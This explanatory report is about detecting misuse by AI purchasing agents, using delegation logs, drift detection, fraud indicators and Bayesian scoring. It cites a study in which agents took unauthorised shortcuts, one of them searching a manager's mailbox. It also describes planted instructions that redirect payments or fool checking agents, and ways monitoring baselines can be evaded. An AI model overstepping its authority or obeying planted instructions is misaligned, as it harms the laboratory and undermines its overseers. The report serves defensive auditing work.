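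Mishra and Sharad argue that adding a text field called "delegation" to existing logs would not be enough, because an agent could write anything in it. There would also be no rule about who may create an identifier, no link from a sub-agent's identifier to the original, and no defined meaning for an empty field.

The design's minimal record has no amount or payment identifier, and its four basic verbs do not include buying, so a developer would have to add all three to use it for purchasing. A more serious problem arises if one run of the agent can use both D1 and D2. The agent might then attach D2 to a cell-culture order, by mistake or because D1 has no money left. The gateway's check for identifiers that appear with more than one principal would not catch this, because the manager issued both D1 and D2. A separate credential for each project, tied to its own runs, would make the swap harder.

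Combined orders are also a problem. If the agent buys one $300 case of gloves for both projects and the record has only one delegation identifier, the whole case is charged to one project. The laboratory would have to split the order or extend the record format.

### One cap, several sub-agents

A record of the delegation chain matters most when the agent that pays is not the one that received the task. An article published by O'Reilly describes a payer who asks a bookkeeping agent for a payment, and the bookkeeping agent passes the request to a banking agent. Only the banking agent needs the power to move money, so the bank's log may name only that agent. If several agents share one service account, the log does not show which of them acted.

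*Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes two measures of how well a system preserves such chains. Attribution completeness is the share of actions for which an investigator can recover the whole chain, and attribution chain depth is the average number of links recovered. If the auditor can follow four of the laboratory's six charges back to the manager, completeness is 67%. A laboratory could use this measure to compare two logging systems before anything goes wrong.

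Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe an "attribution gap", in which a request passes every identity check but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. They argue that this is more dangerous than a request with no valid identity, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments. The survey's announcement on Business Wire refers instead to tracing actions "to a human or system", so the share that can always trace actions to a person may be lower than 28%.

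Even a complete chain does not track total spending. *AIP* (2026), a proposed protocol for signed delegation between agents, lets one agent give another a budget inside a signed token. The budget limits spending under that token, but the check at the time of use does not add up earlier spending. Two sub-agents with valid $600 tokens could spend $1,200 between them unless another system tracked the total.

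Keeping count of payments is difficult when messages get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinating agent has permission for two payments and allows each of two workers to make one. Worker B pays. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply never arrives, so the coordinator assumes A has failed and takes back its allowance. B uses that allowance for a second payment, and then A's payment goes through. The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although each step looked reasonable at the time.

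Delegation identifiers would let an auditor see that three payments were made under a permission for two, but only after the money was spent. Zhu and Wang would prevent the third payment by keeping A's allowance reserved until the payment system provides proof that the payment either succeeded or will never happen. If no proof arrives, the allowance is permanently lost. They tested this design with model checking and by deliberately crashing programs, not with working purchasing agents.

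### When an agent starts buying new kinds of things

Once the records identify the delegation, a monitoring system can look for changes in what the agent does under it. Mishra and Sharad define a delegation's envelope as the set of things an agent has done under that delegation and its descendants. Each entry combines a type of service, an action, a type of resource and a sensitivity label. Drift occurs when the envelope expands without a new approval that accounts for the change, for example when the agent acts on a new type of resource.

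In their example, an agent asked to summarise quarterly sales reads the sales spreadsheet and searches customer records, then reads a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large chat channel. A comparable change for the laboratory's agent would be buying a software subscription after three months of gloves and pipette tips. The check would compare the new purchase with the earlier ones and look for an approval, without reading the agent's instructions or reasoning.

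Mishra and Sharad sketch a detector but do not test it. The detector builds a baseline from the delegation's early events, then flags a later, high-impact addition if the lineage contains no approval after it. Taken literally, this rule gets the order wrong for purchasing, because a manager normally approves a subscription before the agent buys it. That earlier approval would not count, but a hurried approval the next day would clear the flag. A working version should accept earlier approvals that cover the purchase and report later ones separately. It should also distinguish a one-off approval from a wider permission, as in the payment protocol proposed in *Provable Authority* (2026), where approving one large purchase leaves the agent's standing limits unchanged.

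The baseline is another weakness. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested 13 language models on 648 simulated tasks. Agents could complete each task within their authority, but each also included a tempting shortcut outside it. No attacker was involved. The most capable models took an unauthorised step in 43% to 61% of runs. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email also searched a manager's mailbox. Because every task included a tempting shortcut, these rates do not show how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use.

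Most of the overstepping Cao and colleagues found was collecting too much data early in the task. If purchasing agents behave similarly, a baseline built from early events would include misuse as normal behavior. A baseline taken from the written scope of the delegation would avoid this if the manager had written that scope precisely enough to compare with purchases.

Several of the laboratory's losses would not expand the envelope. Two $450 enzyme orders have the same type of service, action and product as a single permitted order, and an overcharged case of pipette tips looks like every earlier case. The drift check is therefore best suited to detecting an agent that starts buying outside its usual categories, and it reveals little about amounts.

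### The simulated test

Mishra and Sharad tested how well the usual grouping methods reconstruct delegations in synthetic data. Their simulation had 10,000 users, 100,000 agents, and shared files, code repositories and chat channels. Between 10% and 40% of users had overlapping delegations, and 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. The agents made no purchases, so the results apply to purchasing only to the extent that purchase records get mixed up in the same way.

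The simulated agents followed three workflows, with 3,000 runs of each. In the parallel workflow, an agent read from several services at once and then combined the results. In the sub-agent workflow, agents started other agents and passed authority to them. In the retry workflow, agents failed, went back and tried again.

Mishra and Sharad tested three methods of regrouping the events. The first used trace identifiers, or session or task numbers when those were missing, and left an event on its own if it had none of these. The second used time windows of 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, and they reported whichever worked best. The third, which they consider close to current practice in security monitoring, merged the trace and session groups using time, user, agent and service.

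They measured ambiguity, which is the number of different groupings consistent with the log, and delegation recall, which is the share of a delegation's events that a method recovers. Delegation recall does not measure the share of misuse that a detector flags.

| Workflow and measure | Trace identifier | Time window | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel: median ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel: median recall (5th percentile) | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
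| Sub-agents: median ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Sub-agents: median recall (5th percentile) | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries: median ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries: median recall (5th percentile) | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These values are from Mishra and Sharad's results table. In their text, they instead attribute the ambiguity of 10,856 to trace identifiers and the recall of 0.79 to the combined method.

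Neither measure is enough by itself. Trace identifiers left only one grouping in the parallel workflow, but that grouping recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events. The combined method's perfect recall doesn't show that it separates delegations correctly, because a method that puts every event into one group also has perfect recall. Such a method would put the laboratory's six charges into one $1,100 group, with a recall of 1 for both projects and no way to check either cap. Mishra and Sharad do not report how many events from other delegations each method included by mistake, which matters just as much for checking a spending limit.

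Trace identifiers failed because a typical delegation was split across many causally unconnected groups of events, with 35 in the parallel workflow and 55 in the retry workflow. In the sub-agent workflow, each delegation produced a single connected trace, but Mishra and Sharad call this a coincidence of their set-up. The good median recall there is therefore weak evidence that trace identifiers work with real sub-agents.

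The gateway achieved an ambiguity of 1 and a recall of 1 for the events it covered. Mishra and Sharad say this follows from the design, since the gateway's own labels supplied the correct answers. The experiment therefore measures how badly the alternatives perform but does not independently test the gateway. In a smaller trial with real calls to software tools, the labels added 247 bytes to each event, and the gateway delayed 95% of requests by less than 0.3 milliseconds.

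### Purchases outside the gateway

The perfect score also excludes events the gateway did not record. In the synthetic runs, the gateway covered 80% of tool calls, with a separate 5% probability that an event bypassed it. In the smaller trial, these figures were 95% and 1%. Missing records are particularly harmful when an auditor has to add up amounts. If each of the laboratory's six charges had an independent 80% chance of passing through the gateway, the gateway would record all six only about 26% of the time, or about 74% of the time at 95% coverage. So a recorded total of $560 under D1 does not prove that the project stayed below $600.

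An agent may bypass the gateway simply because nobody connected it. According to the headline of a Cloud Security Alliance survey announcement, 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents in their systems. Mishra and Sharad suggest keeping a list of approved tools, investigating any that unexpectedly produce no records, and blocking connections that avoid the gateway. Comparing the bank statement with the gateway's records would also reveal purchases missing from those records, although the statement won't show which delegation, if any, they belonged to.

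An insider could also go through the gateway but request many small delegations instead of one large one, which is structuring applied to permissions. Each delegation would look modest, and those requested separately would have no common parent. The auditor would have to group them by principal, which fails if the technician works through the manager's account.

For the purchases it covers, the gateway records who acted and under which permission, but not whether anyone intended the purchase. When a planted instruction redirects the glove payment, the record correctly shows D1, the manager and the agent, because the agent did act under that permission.

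## Which methods for detecting human purchasing fraud still work?

An auditor who knows which permission a purchase used still has to decide whether the purchase was proper. Auditors of company purchasing cards have long faced the same task, because the cards also let employees buy things without asking first. They look for indicators, which are features of the records that are more common in misuse than in proper use. Many indicators concern the money and still apply when the buyer is an agent. Others concern a person's habits, and an agent has different habits or none. The audits and surveys behind these methods cover human buyers, so we mostly have to infer how well each method works for agents.

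### Split orders, duplicates and blocked sellers

The simplest tests apply a fixed rule to the payment records. To find split orders, the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) groups purchases with the same date, cardholder and card number, then flags each group that totals more than $10,000, the limit for small purchases. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA’s Charge Card Program* (2024) reports 12,144 potential splits among 6.5 million purchases in a year, totaling more than $188 million, or about $15,500 per group. The inspector general did not check individual purchases, so the test does not show how many of the splits were real.

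For the laboratory's $500 limit, the computation would run as follows:

1. List the orders placed under one delegation by time, and set aside any single order above $500, which already breaks the limit.
2. Add up the remaining orders in every 24-hour window.
3. Flag each window with a total above $500.

The two $450 enzyme orders total $900, so the test flags them. It also flags $300 of gloves and $250 of reagents bought on the same morning, although these are unrelated purchases. Requiring the same supplier would remove this false alarm, but it would miss an agent that buys half its enzyme from each of two suppliers. Matching on the product avoids both problems if the records describe products consistently. A moving time window is better than a calendar date because orders placed just before and just after midnight have different dates.

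A duplicate test looks for purchases that match on date, seller, card and amount. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit of the VA's 2019 purchases in which this rule flagged 1.8 million potential duplicates, worth more than $400 million, out of just over 7 million transactions. That is about a quarter of the transactions, and many of them were probably legitimate. A hospital may well buy the same item from the same seller several times a day, and the rule can't distinguish those purchases from accidental repeats. For purchases by agents, the test can distinguish them better if the records give each intended purchase its own identifier.

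Auditors also search for sellers that an employee has no business reason to pay. *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), a US Government Accountability Office audit, describes a postmaster who charged two internet dating services to his government card for 15 months. These were the only charges on his monthly statements, yet the Postal Service authorised and paid them all. A list of blocked seller categories would catch an agent doing the same. The test is weaker for a general marketplace, which may have the same category whether the agent buys pipette tips or headphones.

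### How many flags led to fraud?

In the card audits, rules like these found procedural violations far more often than theft. Inspectors general at 20 US agencies reviewed purchases from the six months to March 2017. FEDweek's *IG council calls for tighter controls over purchase cards* reports that they marked more than 560,000 of 1.8 million purchases as potentially improper, then examined a sample from the quarter they considered riskiest. The sample contained 1,255 transactions worth about $1.3 million, according to the inspectors' joint report, CIGIE's *Purchase Card Initiative Report* (2018). Of these, 501 (about 40%) broke purchasing rules, but the inspectors found no evidence of fraud.

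An auditor of agents would count some of those failures as misuse and not others. A split order exceeds the terms of the permission even if the laboratory needs the goods, while a purchase with a missing receipt breaks a paperwork rule but may otherwise be proper. Investigators following up allegations of splitting at one VA medical centre found that 37 of 130 sampled purchases were real splits, according to another item in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The limit for supplies was $3,000, and one cardholder there bought hospital bed cables for about $2,900, then made a second purchase 22 minutes later.

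Poor paperwork leaves auditors with nothing to test. In its 2008 audit, GAO drew a random sample of purchases and asked agencies to show that each was authorised and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. It estimated that 41% of purchases failed at least one of these checks. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) sampled 300 of more than 17 million small purchases and found incomplete approval records for 22%, but little evidence of fraud.

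The 2017 audit also found an arrangement much like the laboratory's at the Department of the Interior, which had given its cardholders blanket authority for most small purchases and required no record of a request or an approval. GAO wanted broad but limited advance approvals, but the department declined because it expected the extra work to cost more than it would save. That objection carries less weight for agents than it did for people, because an agent can record the request behind each order with almost no extra work. The check on delivery still needs a person, at least for physical goods. If somebody in the laboratory counts the boxes and signs for them, the auditor has a record that neither the agent nor the supplier wrote.

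### Comparing an order with earlier orders

A purchase can satisfy every rule and still be out of character. To test for this, an auditor calculates how far an order lies from the buyer's usual orders:

*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the new amount, *m* is the mean of the earlier amounts and *s* is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose the agent's last ten orders were $100, $180, $140, $260, $120, $200, $300, $160, $220 and $320. The mean is $200 and the standard deviation is about $75. For the $480 of gloves that the laboratory didn't need, *z* is (480 − 200) / 75, or about 3.7. If the auditor reviews every order with a *z* above 2.5, the cutoff is about $387.

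The same test misses the overpriced pipette tips, because $260 is an ordinary amount for this agent and *z* is only 0.8. Comparing the price with earlier purchases of the same tips would work better. If the last five cases cost $195, $200, $200, $205 and $200, the standard deviation is about $3.50 and *z* is about 17. An auditor therefore needs each agent's purchase history by product and by supplier as well as overall.

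A buyer's own history is no help if the misuse has gone on from the start. GAO describes a Forest Service cardholder who embezzled more than $642,000 over six years, which is long enough for the payments to become that cardholder's normal pattern. Comparing such a buyer with peers can expose the misuse. The formula stays the same, but *m* and *s* come from other people who do similar work. A laboratory that buys storage boxes every month would stand out if comparable laboratories buy them once a year. Peers also provide a starting point for a new agent with no history.

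### First digits and Benford's law

Some auditors examine the first digits of a large set of amounts. According to Benford's law, in many collections of numbers that range over several powers of ten, the share that begins with the digit *d* is

*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many sets of financial records begin with 1, 9.7% with 4 and 4.6% with 9. People who invent invoice amounts tend to use first digits more evenly, and people who keep purchases just under a limit produce too many of one first digit. With a $500 limit, an auditor would look for too many amounts that begin with 4.

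A limit on order size can make honest purchases fail a test based on Benford's law. Suppose an agent's honest orders range from $10 to $500 and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Amounts beginning with 1 to 4 can be tens or hundreds of dollars, while those beginning with 5 to 9 can only be tens. About 82% of the orders would therefore begin with 1 to 4, compared with 70% under Benford's law. For 300 orders with exactly this pattern, the usual chi-squared statistic is about 22, well above the 15.5 threshold for rejecting Benford's law at the 5% level.

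The test is also less reliable for agents because many of their payments repeat. If an agent buys the same $180 case of gloves every week, too many amounts start with 1. Payments to an online service that charges a fixed price per query all start with the same digit. A better test compares the first digits with those of the agent's earlier payments under the same limit and for the same kinds of goods. Even this can only show that a set of payments looks odd, not which payment to investigate, and two enzyme orders would not visibly change the result.

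### Links between buyers and sellers

Insiders often need a seller who will pass the money back to them. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found corruption, which includes kickbacks and conflicts of interest, in 83% of the 117 frauds by purchasing staff. Auditors look for these arrangements by comparing suppliers' addresses, telephone numbers and bank accounts with those of employees. They also look for buyers who send an unusually large share of orders to one supplier.

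The Forest Service cardholder paid the money to a live-in boyfriend, and the couple shared a bank account. Comparing payees' accounts with the account that received the cardholder's salary might have revealed the link early. GAO reports that the agency instead learned of the scheme from a whistleblower.

A purchasing agent has no relatives and usually no bank account of its own, so the auditor has to look for links between the seller and the people around the agent. In the storage box case, the supplier is linked to the technician who requested the order, so an auditor who searches only for connections to the named buyer will find nothing. The search should also cover the manager who wrote the permission and the company that provides the agent, since a provider may earn commission from certain sellers.

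Human purchasing systems often record the requester, buyer and approver separately. *Applied Machine Learning to Anomaly Detection in Enterprise Purchase Processes* (Herreros-Martínez, Magdalena-Benedicto et al., 2024) covers two companies, one of which had 122 people requesting goods, 11 buying them and 76 approving purchases from 988 suppliers. If an agent's log records all three roles under the agent's identifier, it loses the connections this test needs.

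Concentration on one supplier may suggest a kickback when the buyer is human, but an agent may simply keep choosing the first acceptable search result. The laboratory can still lose money that way, though interviewing the staff won't solve the problem.

### Classifiers and the shortage of known cases

A trained classifier learns from past purchases labelled as fraudulent or proper, then estimates how closely each new purchase resembles the fraudulent ones. It can combine many features at once, but companies have few labels to train it on. An internal audit department can investigate only a small fraction of purchases, and the rest remain unlabelled and cannot be assumed to be proper.

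In *Automatic Procurement Fraud Detection with Machine Learning*, Bai and Qiu (2023) trained neural networks on an unusually large set of purchases by the Chinese delivery company SF Express, about 25,000 of them fraudulent and 25,000 not. The features included the price, quantity, supplier, product group and purchasing group. They judged the models useful but in need of improvement.

Such a judgement is uncertain because the study took all its proper purchases from five dates with no known fraud and included each purchase's serial number among the input features. If serial numbers follow the calendar, a network could score well by learning which numbers belong to those five dates, which would not help it detect fraud on other dates.

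The data set also has equal numbers of fraudulent and proper purchases. Fraud is rarer in real purchasing, so a smaller share of a classifier's flags would be correct. If 90% of its flags were correct on this data set, only about 8% would be correct where 1% of purchases are fraudulent.

Labeled cases of misuse are even scarcer for agents, which haven't been buying for long. The few confirmed cases are probably of kinds that people already knew how to find. Labels may also go out of date when the provider replaces the model. Simulated payments come with labels, but a classifier trained on them learns the definition of misuse built into the simulator.

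Unsupervised methods look for unusual purchases without needing labels. Herreros-Martínez and colleagues tried several on about 65,700 real purchase records from two companies. They applied the *z* test, with a threshold of 2.5, to each column of the whole dataset rather than to each buyer's history. They also used DBSCAN, which flags a record that has too few close neighbours and does not lie beside a dense group. The other methods were k-means, which sorts records into groups around central points, and isolation forests, which repeatedly split the records at random and flag those that are soon isolated.

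These methods need numbers, so Herreros-Martínez and colleagues tried four ways of converting suppliers and product categories into figures, such as using the average order amount for each supplier. The number of flags depended heavily on the conversion. At the first company, the *z* test and DBSCAN together flagged between 2,286 and 4,721 records, or 8% to 17% of the total. Without labels, nobody could tell which list contained more fraud. The researchers dropped two other single-column tests because they flagged more records than the companies' specialists could review. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't show whether the tests were accurate.

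Their remedy was to combine the candidates from different methods into one ranked list and to show specialists which features made each record unusual. That would suit the laboratory too. An unsupervised method can help the auditor decide where to look first, and it can find patterns that no rule covers. It can't distinguish a fraudulent purchase from a rare but necessary one, such as a replacement freezer. It will also miss misuse that has become common, because orders from a supplier that always overcharges form a dense group of their own and don't look unusual.

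The auditor can collect labels by reviewing a random sample alongside the flagged orders. GAO did both in 2008 and stated that it could not estimate how common fraud was from the purchases it found by searching for suspicious patterns. A random sample allows that estimate, but it has to be large when misuse is rare. If 1% of the agent's orders are misuse, a sample of 300 will contain three cases on average and has about a 5% chance of containing none.

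### Tips and the behaviour of fraudsters

Most of the tests above uncover only a small share of the fraud that companies discover. In ACFE's survey, tips uncovered 43% of 2,402 cases, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and automated transaction monitoring 3%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%.

The 3% does not measure how well automated monitoring works, because only about half of the organisations had proactive data monitoring when the fraud occurred. Those that had it lost a median of $70,000, compared with $150,000 at those without it. Part of that difference may come from other controls, since large organisations are much more likely than small ones to have both monitoring and most other safeguards. The survey asked each examiner for the largest case they had recently investigated, and only if they were reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.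 It therefore under-represents small and unsolved frauds and omits those that nobody noticed.

Colleagues may notice the technician unloading boxes from his own company and report him, but an agent working alone has no colleagues to see it read a planted instruction. That leaves the people who receive the goods and the suppliers who lose orders as sources of tips. A laboratory that replaces its buyers with an agent should give both groups an easy way to report problems, because it is losing tips from colleagues, which have been the most productive source of detections.

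Behavioural warning signs are also lost when an agent does the purchasing. ACFE reports that 84% of perpetrators showed at least one such sign, including 39% who lived beyond their means and 29% who had financial difficulties. These figures are of limited use because the examiners already knew who was guilty and the survey has no comparison group of honest employees, many of whom also have money problems. An agent has no personal finances, so the signs can only point to a person who uses it, such as the technician.

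An employee's refusal to take leave is a warning sign of fraud because a substitute might discover the scheme. Organisations with compulsory leave or job rotation had a median fraud loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 at those without. Agents don't need leave, but the laboratory could imitate this control by sending an agent's requests to another provider's agent for one week, without letting the substitute pay, and comparing the suppliers and prices each chose. A consistent difference would justify a closer check, though it may only mean that one agent is better at choosing purchases.

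### Which indicators carry over to agents

The table sorts the main indicators by what happens to them when software does the buying.

| Indicator | With an agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | Keeps its meaning | Paying twice for one need costs the same whoever pays. Automatic retries make it more common. |
| Split order | Keeps its meaning | The combined total exceeds the limit, whether the cause is a dishonest buyer or a planning error. |
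| New payee | Keeps its meaning, with more false alarms | A redirected payment often goes to an unfamiliar account, but an agent that searches widely also finds new honest sellers. |
| Blocked category | Keeps its meaning | The permission excludes the goods regardless of the buyer. |
| Supplier linked to staff | Keeps its meaning | The person behind the request can still profit. |
| Great speed | Changes | Ten orders in a minute suggest a script or a thief when the card belongs to a person. For an agent they may be one restocking task, or a loop that keeps buying. |
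| Night-time activity | Changes | An agent has no office hours. A night order matters if the task should start only after a request from staff. |
| Round-the-clock volume | Changes | A person has to sleep, so continuous buying suggests a shared or stolen credential. An agent can run all day, and the total spent matters more. |
| Regular or identical amounts | Changes | They may point to invented invoices from a person, but a scheduled order produces them honestly. |
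| Surge before a budget expires | Changes | People may spend money to avoid losing it. An agent is likely to do so only if its instructions or the way it plans lead it to. |
| Typing rhythm | Vanishes | An agent that sends orders directly to a seller's system types nothing, and one that operates a browser produces artificial keystrokes. |
| Device and location | Vanish as signs of who is buying | Many agents may run on the same provider's servers, and the provider can move them between data centres. |
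| Lifestyle | Vanishes | The agent has no income or possessions. |
| Refusal to take leave | Vanishes | The agent has no leave to refuse. |

Device and location checks are still useful only for detecting stolen credentials. If the laboratory's agent always runs on its provider's servers, an order from a home internet connection suggests that somebody has stolen the agent's credential. However, an impersonator who rents servers from the same provider would pass this check.

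Most indicators that change meaning when the buyer is an agent depend on a comparison with normal behaviour, and a baseline learned from people can cause both false alarms and missed misuse when applied to agents. Suppose human buyers place an average of six orders a day, with a standard deviation of two. A test with a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations above the mean flags any buyer who places more than 11 orders in a day. An agent that places 40 small orders a day will trigger an alert every day until someone disables the test.

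Now suppose the human orders average $900 with a standard deviation of $400, and the system flags amounts above $1,900. The agent's $480 order of unneeded gloves is far above the agent's average of $200 but well below the human average, so the system doesn't flag it. Combining people and agents into one baseline doesn't help much, because the wider spread hides unusual purchases by both.

### Updates that move the baseline

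Even a baseline learned from the agent itself can become obsolete as soon as the provider installs a new model or somebody edits the agent's instructions, because either can change how the agent behaves. The laboratory may not know about the change. A human buyer's habits may also change, for example after a promotion, but the change is usually gradual and colleagues know about it.

Suppose an update leads the agent to combine two deliveries into one to save on shipping. Its average order rises from $200 to $400, while its monthly spending stays the same. The old orders had a standard deviation of $75, so an average new order has a *z* of about 2.7 when compared with them. If the new amounts are spread evenly around their average, the monitoring system now flags more than half of the agent's proper purchases.

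Resetting the baseline after an update can instead hide misuse. If the mean is now $400 and the spread is unchanged, the $480 of unneeded gloves has a *z* of only 1.1. Any misuse that begins with the update is also recorded in the new baseline as normal behaviour. An attacker who knows the date of an update could exploit the period when the system is still learning.

If each purchase record includes the model version, the version of the instructions and the tools available to the agent, the auditor can check whether a change in purchasing coincides with an update. A jump in order size that coincides with a new version probably has a technical cause, although the new behaviour may still be misuse. Before an update goes live, the laboratory can also run the new version on last month's requests without letting it pay, then compare its choices with the old version's orders. Until the new version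 has enough purchase history, the auditor can use tests that need no baseline, such as checking spending limits and comparing the price charged with the price quoted.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Comparison with peers has a similar weakness, because the peers may be copies of the same agent. Suppose twenty laboratories use one provider's purchasing agent. After an update, it reads "case of 10" as a single box and orders ten times too many gloves for every laboratory. The peer average rises too, so no laboratory stands out.

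Independent human errors are spread out over time. If twenty buyers each have a 1% chance of making a certain mistake on a given day, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will make it, and practically no chance that all of them will. If twenty copies of an agent share a fault that appears on 1% of days, all twenty laboratories overspend on the same days. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but the copies' mistakes arrive together and can overwhelm the people who review flags.

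If twenty copies of one agent make the same strange purchase on the same morning, a shared update or an instruction planted on a popular product page is a more likely explanation than collusion. Auditors who relied on their experience with people would misread the pattern, because twenty employees who did this would probably have agreed to it. Suspecting collusion is reasonable when the buyers are human, since ACFE found two or more perpetrators in 49% of its cases.

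A peer group should therefore include agents from other providers or people who buy the same goods. Some measures from outside the purchasing system also help, such as the number of gloves the laboratory uses in a month. The provider can most easily notice that the orders of all twenty customers changed within the same hour, because it can see them all, but it also has the most to lose from announcing the fault. An auditor who receives twenty flags from such an event should treat them as one finding with twenty victims, because the copies are not independent evidence.

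## How can several weak indicators be combined?

Most indicators that still work when the buyer is an agent are weak. Proper purchases often go to a new supplier or fall just under a limit, so an auditor who investigated every purchase with one of these features would find mostly false alarms. Several weak indicators together can still make misuse likely, and probability theory gives a rule for calculating how likely.

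### Multiplying the odds

The rule uses odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Let *M* stand for misuse and *E* for an indicator that the auditor has observed. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of misuse and of proper activity once *E* is known:

*P*(*M* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *M*) *P*(*M*) / *P*(*E*)

*P*(not *M* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | not *M*) *P*(not *M*) / *P*(*E*)

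Dividing the first line by the second removes *P*(*E*):

posterior odds = prior odds × *P*(*E* | *M*) / *P*(*E* | not *M*)

The prior odds come from the base rate. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the indicator appears in misuse than in proper use. A second indicator multiplies the odds again, provided that the two are independent both within misuse and within proper activity. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

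ln(posterior odds) = ln(prior odds) + ln *L*₁ + ln *L*₂ + …

A monitoring system can therefore give each indicator a fixed number of points and add them up.

This example applies the rule to the laboratory, using assumed figures. Misuse occurs in 1 of every 1,000 agent-weeks, where an agent-week is one week of one agent's purchases. In one agent-week, the auditor finds four indicators.

| Indicator | Assumed likelihood ratio | Points (ln) | Probability of misuse so far |
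|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| New supplier | 4 | 1.39 | 0.4% |
| Order just under the limit | 6 | 1.79 | 2.3% |
| Second order within the hour | 5 | 1.61 | 10.7% |
| Rare category of goods | 3 | 1.10 | 26% |

The strongest indicator, the order just under the limit, would by itself raise the probability of misuse only from 0.1% to 0.6%. All four indicators together multiply the odds by 360 and raise the probability to about 26%. That is far from proof, but an auditor who can review only a few weeks should start with this one.

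The 0.6% applies only if the auditor has not looked for the other three indicators. Looking for an indicator and not finding it is evidence against misuse. If 40% of misuse weeks and 10% of proper weeks include a new supplier, the ratio for finding one is 4, and the ratio for finding none is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. A system that adds points for indicators it finds but never subtracts points for those it doesn't will overestimate the likelihood of misuse by agents that place many orders.

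Likelihood ratios estimated from small samples are unreliable. *Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer models for combining multiple sources of evidence* (Daniel, 2021) gives an example in which 7 of 30 transactions are fraudulent, and one detection rule fires on 1 of the 7 frauds and 2 of the 23 genuine payments. The rule's ratio is about 1.6, but it would be 3.3 if the rule had fired on one more fraud and zero if it had fired on one fewer. Multiplying by zero would cancel every other indicator, so analysts usually avoid zeros by adding a small amount to each count.

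### When two indicators have one cause

The 26% figure also assumes that the four indicators are independent, but two of them probably aren't. An agent that splits a $900 enzyme order produces an order just under the limit and a second order within the hour. If the second indicator adds nothing to the first, the auditor should count the pair once. The ratios then multiply to 4 × 6 × 3 = 72, and the probability of misuse falls from 26% to about 7%.

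*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines indicators for an unrelated purpose, illustrates the error of counting the same evidence twice with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Two different newspapers that rely on the same wire service would give him somewhat more evidence, but less than two independent reports.

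Whether a shared cause weakens the evidence depends on how often the two indicators appear together in weeks without misuse, as another set of assumed figures shows.

| | Misuse weeks | Proper weeks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order just under the limit | 30% | 5% | 6 |
| Second order within the hour | 25% | 5% | 5 |
| Both, if they are independent | 7.5% | 0.25% | 30 |
| Both, if proper orders are often split too | 24% | 4% | 6 |
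| Both, if only misuse links them | 24% | 0.25% | 96 |

Proper purchases might show both indicators because a supplier ships from two warehouses and the agent places an order with each. In that case, the pair is no stronger as evidence than the first indicator alone. If the two coincide in proper weeks only by chance, the pair is much stronger evidence than we would calculate by assuming independence, and the probability of misuse rises to about 54%. An auditor who always discounts related indicators will therefore miss some of the best evidence.

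Real procurement indicators overlap heavily. In *Validating corruption risk measures*, Gnaldi and Del Sarto (2023) computed fifteen indicators of corruption risk for 7,900 Italian public bodies, using tenders published in 2017. Three of the indicators came in two versions, one by number of contracts and one by value, and each pair had a correlation between 0.83 and 0.89. A model with five underlying dimensions described the fifteen indicators adequately, although it explained almost none of the variation in two indicators based on timing. An auditor who multiplied fifteen ratios for these indicators would count some risks two or three times.

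These correlations cover all the public bodies, because nobody knew which of them were corrupt. The multiplication rule requires the indicators to be independent within misuse and, separately, within proper activity. Where misuse is rare, the overall correlation mostly describes proper activity, so an auditor can estimate the correlation within proper activity without any confirmed cases of misuse.

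Checkers can also share a cause of error. The 2026 paper *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* argues, without reporting an experiment, that a company gains little by having a second AI agent check the first if both use the same model and software connections, because an instruction hidden in a supplier's note may fool both. If each agent misses one such note in five, two independent agents would both miss only 4% of them, but two agents that miss the same notes would still miss 20%.

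### Learning the weights from past cases

The simplest remedy is to replace the two overlapping indicators with one joint feature, such as "two orders for the same product within an hour that together exceed the limit", and estimate one ratio for it. The auditor needs enough confirmed cases of misuse to count how often the joint feature appears in them. Doing the same for every combination soon becomes impractical, since four yes-or-no indicators have 16 combinations and ten have 1,024.

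An auditor can also leave out indicators that repeat others. Langley (2013), in *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers*, used a program to search for a subset of features that worked well together, which improved accuracy where the features were correlated. The auditor still needs labelled cases to compare the subsets.

Logistic regression keeps all the indicators but estimates their points together:

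ln(odds of misuse) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is 1 if the indicator is present and 0 if it is absent. Because the method fits all the weights at once, two indicators that usually appear together share points instead of each receiving the full amount. If a pair is stronger evidence than its two weights add up to, the auditor can add a term for the pair.

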